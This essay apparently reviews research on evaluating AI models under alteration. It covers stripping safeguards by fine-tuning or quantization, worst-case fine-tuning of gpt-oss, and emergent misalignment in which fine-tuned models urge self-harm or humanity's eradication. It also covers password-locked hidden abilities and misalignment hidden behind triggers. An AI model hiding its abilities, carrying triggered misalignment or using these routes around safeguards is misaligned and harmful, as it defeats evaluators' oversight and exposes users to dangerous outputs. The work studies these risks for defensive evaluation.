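AISI and METR test recent models and try to get good performance out of them. Most academic papers do neither, judging by the audit in *Frontier Lag*, which Gringras and Salahshoor first posted in May 2026 and revised in September. They searched a large research index for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task, in areas such as medicine, law and programming. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the search found about 60% of the relevant papers from 2023 onwards.

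One analysis compared the most capable model tested in each paper with the most capable one available to the public at the time of the test. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

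The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text state their test dates. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median was 3.52. Papers that state their dates may be more careful, so that figure may not apply to the others, but I would not rely on the 10.45-point median.

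 The direction of the result is firmer than its size, since the gap stayed positive under every assumption they tried.

In 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, the best model used was still GPT-3.5 or older, although many of these papers identify the model only as "ChatGPT", so the audit had to assume a version. For 4,014 papers where the researchers could have chosen a stronger model from the same family, the median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. Moving GPT-4's release date by one day, to the date OpenAI gives, changes which pairs qualify and lowers that median to 8.54.

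All of this concerns the choice of a weaker model. Researchers can also run a good model badly, but the audit can only count what papers disclose about how the model was run. Among papers with readable full text, 71.9% describe their prompting strategy, but of those that tested models able to use tools, only 5.6% report whether the model had any. Just 1.18% report every setting that applied. Readers of the other papers can't tell how much better the model could have done.

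Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model or set-up. They checked whether papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference.

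## How results change when the weights are altered

In most of the measurements below, altering a model's weights changes its refusals a great deal and its ability much less.

### Base models and the training that follows

Models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training, according to several studies cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A base model should therefore do about as well as the chatbot made from it on a test of pure knowledge, as long as the score doesn't depend on how the model phrases its answer.

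*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) uses a scoring method that meets this condition. For each multiple-choice question, it compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as its first token and counts the most likely letter as the model's answer. A chatbot therefore gets a score even if its most likely reply is a refusal. The method would also work on a base model whose most likely continuation is another exam question.

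Tasks with many steps offer no such shortcut. OpenAI had trained its open-weight model gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, yet most of its failures on hacking tasks had little to do with hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that it misjudged time limits, had trouble with its tools, made too little use of hints and gave up on promising approaches too soon. A base model, which has had none of this training, would probably fail the same tasks nearly every time, even if it knew as much about computer security.

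A score near zero from a base model on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the model is harmless, because a modest amount of further training might make its knowledge usable. How much training this would take is not well known. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Muennighoff and colleagues in which longer reasoning and fine-tuning on a few examples significantly improved on a model's advertised capabilities. They add that researchers poorly understand such untapped capabilities in open-weight models.

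### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, wanted to estimate how dangerous an open-weight model becomes once its safeguards are gone. The direct way would be to give the model realistic requests for help with weapons and compare its answers with those of experts. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could be a security risk. So they multiplied two things that are easier to measure:

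effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves but test knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model helps with. The safety gap is the difference in the product of accuracy and compliance between the released model and the same model without its safeguards.

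Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 60% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of the harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. If it loses its safeguards and complies with 95% of the requests, while its accuracy stays at 60%, its effective dangerous capability rises to 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The safety gap is the difference, 0.54.

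Dombrowski and colleagues measured this for Meta's Llama-3 models (1 billion to 405 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion). On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, but compliance rose to as much as 95% without safeguards.

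Their main finding is that the gap widens as models get larger. This follows almost by arithmetic from the other results. If accuracy A stays the same and compliance rises from c₀ to c₁, then

safety gap = A(c₁ − c₀)

so when the safeguards work about equally well at every size, and fail about equally badly, the gap grows in proportion to accuracy. With 5% and 95% compliance at both ends of the Llama range, the gap would be 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest.

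The real growth is probably steeper, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Correcting for guessing with (A − 0.25)/0.75 gives a score of 40% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest. With this correction, the gap doubles from 0.36 to 0.72.

For the released models, the product was roughly constant with size and below 0.05 in most cases. The exception was the 70-billion Llama, which complied much more often than the others. A developer who tested only the released versions would conclude that a model with 405 billion weights is about as harmless as one with 1 billion.

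Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this measure. The two rates come from different questions, so multiplying them assumes that a model answers dangerous requests as competently as it answers harmless multiple-choice questions. If it answers the dangerous requests less competently, the product is too high. Picking the right letter is much easier than writing instructions that work. One of their two ways of removing safeguards lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, although multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The other had little effect on quality.

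The tests covered only two families of models, with fairly simple safeguards. The largest Llama model had to be run at lower precision, and only one of the two methods could be applied to it.

These models date from 2024, but testers now make the same comparison on the newest ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) of OpenAI's latest flagship model. One variant had all its production safeguards, another lacked the separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse, and a third, which OpenAI has not released, had no biological safeguards.

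The variants with production safeguards refused every request in a test about evading screening. An early variant without the safeguards' classifiers rarely refused, unlike earlier OpenAI models in the same condition, so the classifiers had been hiding a weakness in the model itself. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request without the classifiers. Tests of the finished product alone would have shown every request refused both before and after the fix.

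How much the safety gap matters also depends on the cost of removing the safeguards. Developers of sturdier safeguards often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, the best withstand only several hundred when other researchers try to break them. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, which is negligible under the budget-relative definition of capability for anyone who has the weights.

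People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork may therefore make it less safe without knowing.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from a worrying level.

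OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model it had rated below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In biology, it also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
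|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology (multiple choice) | 1 point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | worse | no clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | worse | clearly better |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | similar | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
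| Professional-level hacking challenges | worse | not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | both 0% | not compared |

The third row shows the largest difference between two forms of the same model. The released gpt-oss scored 0% on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts, who score about 20%.

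The fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had built a training set for that skill. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing requests and to its use of a web browser.

The hacking results changed much less. The released model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals for training to remove. Training on 264 challenges raised its score on the professional ones slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. The browser didn't help much either. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

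Other ways of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. That may be feasible for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but it would probably deter an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system.

They also checked whether removing biology from the training data had made a difference. OpenAI had roughly halved several biological datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Once neither model refused, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the halving seems to have had little effect. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that stricter filtering did limit what specialised protein models could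 do, but the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not significantly advance the frontier. That conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over those models. But their own fine-tuned model may fall short of the real worst case, because the agent software was basic and the training data were limited. The data included no examples of previously unknown weaknesses in real software, for instance.

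Comparing new models with existing ones also has a flaw that better tests can't fix. If ten releases in a row each raise the capability of open-weight models by two points, each passes, but together they add twenty points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

### Other developers

OpenAI's study was unusual at the time. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten language-model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations as of October that year. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with published tests of deliberately altered versions. They found no mention of such tests for the other nine, which included Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1. Those developers may have run such tests without publishing them, but outsiders had results only for the models as released.

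At least one developer has since done something similar. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. Its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. NVIDIA, which also offers Inkling, mentions tests of variants whose refusals had been suppressed.

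Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling's weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. This conclusion also relies on a comparison with other models, so it has the flaw described above. The company does say, though, that matching existing models is not sufficient, and that it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

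Z.AI, a Chinese developer, was one of the nine developers whose 2025 documentation did not mention this. In November 2026 it published a framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. In it, Tse and colleagues write that worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning are necessary before an open release. They also describe how Z.AI released the model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more users got access, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They don't say whether those evaluations included fine-tuned versions.

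### Lower precision

Fine-tuning takes some skill and data, but almost anyone can compress a model. Chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command, as Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*. People typically check whether such a copy is still capable but assume it still refuses the same requests.

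Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In ten of the combinations, the quality of ordinary text fell little or not at all, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points.

| Format | Copies tested | Copies with steady quality but far fewer refusals | Largest change in refusals, as an AI judge counted them |
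|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K (6-bit) | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M (5-bit) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K (2-bit) | 6 | 2 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The number of bits is a poor predictor of how much results change, so "a 4-bit copy" is an incomplete description, much like "a fine copper powder". Three of the formats store weights at about 4 bits, and the largest change was under 3 points for one and over 50 points for the other two.

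The worst case was a GPTQ copy of the smallest Llama. Its refusal rate fell by 68 points while its score for similarity to reference answers rose by more than 8. Someone who screened copies for quality first would have approved it. Some other copies lost both quality and refusals, which is less dangerous because people notice the drop in quality.

Kadadekar relied on AI models to judge the answers. A second judge from a different company agreed with the original labels on about 90% of the 11,470 answers it relabelled, and none of the ten cases changed.

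Kaya found that compression can also strengthen refusals. Kaya studied three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and fixed the main tests in advance. On 400 prompts designed to get around refusals, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time and a 4-bit copy complied 34.8% of the time. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the drop in compliance didn't reflect better judgement.

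Qwen2.5-3B shifted the other way in a different test, which measured how often a model continues a harmful reply that has already begun. An AI judge found harmful content in 18.0% of the original's replies and 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's. The increase was 19.4 points by human labels, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). The third model showed no significant shift in either test.

The two studies got opposite results for Llama-3.2-3B. The refusal rate on openly harmful requests fell by more than 20 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies, while Kaya's default 4-bit copy became more cautious. The studies used different prompts and compression methods, so it is hard to tell which caused the difference. Their results were similar for Q4_K_M, which hardly changed refusals in Kadadekar's tests and caused no shift in the two models on which Kaya tried it.

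Kaya also investigated why the direction varies. To test whether any equally large change to the weights would have the same effect as the rounding errors, Kaya shuffled the errors among the weights or replaced them with random noise of equal size. The models' behaviour then moved by a few points in either direction, with an average change near zero.

Reversing the sign of the real compression errors reversed the shift, and halving them roughly halved it. The effect therefore comes from the specific pattern of errors that a compression method produces. Nobody can predict it from the number of bits, so Kaya recommends comparing each compressed copy with its original.

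Compression also reduces ability, though often not by much. Kaya measured how much probability each copy assigns to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. Δ is the average drop in natural-log probability per token, so a copy typically assigns each token e^(−Δ) times the original's probability. For the default 4-bit copies, Δ was 0.144 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.038 for Llama-3.2-3B, or probabilities about 13% and 4% lower. The 8-bit copies showed almost no drop.

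MXFP4, another 4-bit format, did the most damage by this measure, with a loss of about 23% for Qwen2.5-3B. It did not increase that model's harmful replies, but the default format did, despite doing less damage. So a copy's loss of ability doesn't predict how its refusals change.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same mismatch in medicine, for five models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Qwen2.5-7B kept its medical knowledge best, losing only 1.7% on one exam at 4 bits, but its refusals were not preserved as well. Meditron-7B, a medical model, refused only 10.2% of harmful medical requests before compression and 7.3% after. Refusal rates among the uncompressed models ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a wider spread than compression caused in any single model, so a hospital's choice of model would matter more than its choice of precision.

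Kaya's 8-bit copies complied about as often as the originals overall, but the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, in both directions. A screenshot of a compressed model answering a prompt that the original refused is therefore not evidence that compression made the model less safe.

All of these models are small by current standards, and compression may affect larger ones differently. None of the three studies tested whether compression lets a model do something dangerous that the original could not do at all. That seems unlikely, because compression adds no knowledge and usually makes a model slightly less capable.

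### Emergent misalignment

The changes so far mostly concern whether a model complies with a harmful request. Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless requests.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for the eradication of humanity. Researchers have since produced the effect in many other models by training them on data such as wrong advice, and even on some data in which each item looks harmless.

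This is a change of propensity, since GPT-4o could presumably have written such answers before.

Altering a model's weights can change its test results substantially. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

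These percentages depend a lot on how they are measured. Typically, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Researchers discard incoherent answers and count the remaining ones that score below 30 for alignment. Many studies use fewer than fifty questions, some fewer than ten, and the result can shift substantially with a different scoring model or threshold.

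The usual method can also confuse misalignment with damage. Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model worse at everything, so a model may give dangerous medical advice because it has become incompetent rather than misaligned. Domingues and colleagues therefore built a larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons, and measured ability and refusals alongside it. They left out items on the subject of the fine-tuning, since a model trained on bad medical advice will naturally give more of it.

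They then fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control copy on the same prompts with good answers in place of the bad ones. The control copies showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour, so the bad answers must have caused the change, rather than the subject of the fine-tuning. This also suggests that harmless fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe, at least with the settings they used.

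Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in different ways. Earlier work had found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice gave directly harmful recommendations. A developer who tested a fine-tuned model for only one of these kinds of behavior could easily miss the other.

Researchers disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects. One explanation is that the original model already contains something like a misaligned character, learned from its training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens it.

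*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers fairly direct evidence for this. The researchers identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that seemed to carry the effect. Normal fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned. The figure was 0% when they blocked those directions during fine-tuning, and 27.5% when they blocked the same number of random directions. Adding the same activity to the model without fine-tuning also produced misaligned answers.

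If the disposition is already there, tests of the original might give some warning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The prediction worked with recordings from either the instruction-trained model or the base model. But it covers which questions would get misaligned answers after a particular fine-tuning, and the original developer usually doesn't know what data other people will use.

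Retesting the altered model is the obvious remedy, but the results also depend on which prompts are used. According to Domingues and colleagues, some attempts to prevent emergent misalignment only hide it. The resulting models pass the standard tests but still give misaligned answers when a prompt contains the right trigger.

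## Whether an alteration releases an ability or adds one

When an altered model does something that the tested model didn't, the ability may have been in the original weights, or the alteration may have added it. Grinding iron adds almost none of the energy that the powder releases when it burns, but further training can add knowledge that the original model never had.

If the original model already had the ability, an evaluator who concluded that it didn't was wrong, and a better test could in principle have found the ability. If the alteration added the ability, the conclusion may have been correct at the time, and more testing of the original would not have changed it. The evaluator would have needed to find out how hard it is to teach the model that ability.

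The difference also affects who could produce the hazard. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability may take very little data and computing power to bring out, so people with few resources might manage it. Teaching a missing ability takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict. Before any fine-tuning, however, a model with a latent ability can get the same score as a model without it.

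*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* defines elicitation as training that increases the likelihood of behaviour a model can already practically reach, and creation as training that changes which behaviour it can practically reach.

### Signs of each

A small amount of training data suggests that the ability was already there. Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model learned by adding up, over the training examples, how much worse it predicted each answer than the finished model predicts new ones:

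EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

EDL stands for excess description length and is measured in bits. ℓᵢ is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer i just before training on it, and L is the finished model's average of the same quantity on new questions.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two models start by guessing on four-option questions, so each answer takes 2 bits to encode. After 1,000 training examples, each answer takes 0.5 bits for both models. If one model made the whole improvement after ten examples, its EDL is 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. If the other improved steadily, its EDL is about 1,000 × 0.75 = 750 bits. The second model had to learn 50 times as much to reach the same final score.

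*Bits That Count* reports measurements of this kind on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, and sometimes a single example was enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar result for the number of weights that training has to change. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

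A single example can have a large effect, possibly because it shows the model which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?" The responses "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct, and one example is enough to show which kind the questioner wants.

But a small amount of data can also add something important. If a model knows all of a chemical procedure except one temperature, a single sentence can supply that temperature. A quick early improvement may also just mean that the model has learned the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

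Another sign is whether the data contained the missing content. If a model learns to answer questions about viruses from data that never mention viruses, the answers were probably in the model already. However, a model can also develop new abilities through practice, as programs that play Go have done by developing strategies that were not in any data their developers gave them. Even if the data did contain the content, it may already have been in the model.

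Evaluators can also give the original model many attempts. If it sometimes succeeds by sound reasoning, it already had the ability in some form. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that the ability was missing, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. A correct answer can also be luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given question about 64% of the time.

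Finally, evaluators can train the model on something unrelated. If training on encyclopedia articles about other subjects brings back an ability in biology, the articles can't have supplied it. But if the ability doesn't appear, it may still be hidden. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring those abilities out without it. According to a forum summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, giving worked examples in the prompt or writing the start of the model's answer worked moderately well, and directly adjusting the model's internal activity was not effective. An evaluator who had used only the last method might have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the abilities.

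### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has produced much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities. In the version they dispute, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each answer, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. The model sees no worked solutions, so it learns only from its own attempts and the results of those checks.

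Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion weights, and tested it on 821 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt, on average | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
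|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled a model's success rate on a single attempt, but with many attempts the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a similar comparison on about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

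Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce. To check that the base model wasn't just guessing, they read its reasoning on the seven hardest AIME problems it had solved. They found sound reasoning for five and could not decide about a sixth.

They also tested a model that another developer had trained on worked solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. It beat its base model however many attempts each was given, so a model of this size could learn more. The worked solutions had apparently added an ability that reinforcement learning had not.

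Part of the explanation is that the standard training method scores each attempt relative to the average for the same problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all the attempts fail, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. These are the problems it most needs to learn from.

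Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the 256-attempt score is biased against reinforcement learning. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one in eight succeeds, the model is practically certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise the score, but it makes the model's attempts more alike, which can stop it from solving other problems. The score can therefore fall even if the model has learned to solve something new.

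Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training enabled a model to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the model's score with 256 attempts per problem rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

But the gains from their full method were mostly small. The 256-attempt score rose from 80.9% to 81.1% on one benchmark and stayed at 78.5% on another. The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. Some "new" solutions may also be due to chance, since a model with a small probability of success can fail 256 times before training and succeed afterwards without having improved.

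Chance can't explain the results of a longer, staged training run in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote a new programming language for a puzzle from an old computer game in which the player builds a factory to sort robots, so no model could have seen solutions in that language. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each. These failures, at least 12,800 in total, put its average success rate on that family below about 0.02% with 95% confidence.

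Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on these puzzles because there were no successes to reward. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed. This raised the share of complete solutions only slightly, to less than 1%, but it gave the model some successes to learn from. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

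This is hard to describe as making an existing solution more likely, at least for any realistic number of attempts. The model probably already had the parts of the solution, such as the ability to follow the rules of an unfamiliar language. In Sun and colleagues' other tests, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations of skills, but mostly failed when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach. *OMEGA* (2025) reports similar failures in mathematics, with accuracy near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

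Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled more carefully what the model had learned beforehand. They invented an arithmetic with scrambled number names and taught it to copies of a small model. Some copies learned only to work forwards from the starting number, some learned only to work backwards from the result, and some learned both methods. All scored about 80% on easy problems. After reinforcement learning on harder problems, the forward-only copies levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copies at about 50%. The copies taught both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned which method suited which problem.

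None of the copies invented the method it hadn't been taught. No one could have predicted the outcome from the original scores, because a copy that would reach 95% looked the same as one that would stop at 50%.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that training can make long solutions possible just by making each step more reliable. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time. The training added no new steps, but the original model would almost certainly fail all 256 attempts if tested that many times, and an evaluator would reasonably conclude that it couldn't solve the problem.

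Training on combinations of skills also seems to help models with longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-weight model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-weight model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning alone taught models to solve it with more numbers than they had practised on and with calculation structures they had not seen. In *OMEGA*, however, models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem required both.

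Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as newly built. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) reports that training changed which outputs a model produced but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right.

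By late 2026, the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. Training designed around problems the model never solves can add new abilities, especially if a computer can award partial credit. Hacking probably suits this kind of training better than laboratory biology does, because a program can check how far an attack got.

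These experiments used models with at most about 32 billion weights, and most were much smaller. They show less about what the largest developers' training runs add.

Besides partial credit, a teacher's solutions can help a model get past the failures. Cai and colleagues found the problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning. They did this three times, for a total of about 60 problems. Across five models, the 256-attempt score rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because the data contained solutions that the models had failed to find, the large effect of so little data is weaker evidence than usual that the ability was already there.

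### Models that never learned and models made to forget

Researchers can also study this question by controlling what a model learns in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some of them, they first removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. This filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage, and the models trained on the filtered data did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

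Other models were trained on all the documents and then went through circuit breaking, which is further training to make a model "forget". It scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text and leaves its activity on ordinary text mostly unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge in both kinds of model.

| Attempt to restore the knowledge | Trained without the text | Made to forget it afterwards |
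|---|---|---|
| Further training on hazard-related biology papers | withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | gave way more than ten times sooner |
| Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text | no change | forgetting quickly wore off |
| A passage containing the answer, placed in the prompt | answered well | mostly failed to answer |
| Further training plus the passage | answered well | answered well |

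The Wikipedia result is the clearest evidence in this area that an alteration released an existing ability. The articles did not contain the hazardous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights after the model had "forgotten" it. The same training had no such effect on the filtered models, which had little hazardous biology to recover. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves.

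In the prompt test, the order reversed. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still use a passage that supplied them. Circuit breaking had impaired both recall and the use of such passages. A filtered model may therefore be hazardous with web search even if it is not hazardous without it. O'Brien and colleagues note that the extra danger may be limited when the information is easy to find, because a person could search for it directly.

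The 10,000 steps of training that filtering withstood took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge isn't much. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The biology papers came from a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore increases the budget an attacker needs but doesn't make the ability impossible to acquire.

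One of their failed experiments shows that a rise in score can be misleading. They had another AI model rewrite the biology papers with false information and trained models on the result, hoping to make the hazardous knowledge harder to restore. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions often rose. Incorrect papers can't have taught them the correct facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models got better at exploiting patterns in the questions. Such patterns were common in the original four-option test, where always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers had already moved to harder versions.

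The tested models were small and had no chatbot training, and stronger attacks might have worked better. Filtering also has to be thorough, because halving some of the biology data for gpt-oss seemed to have little effect.

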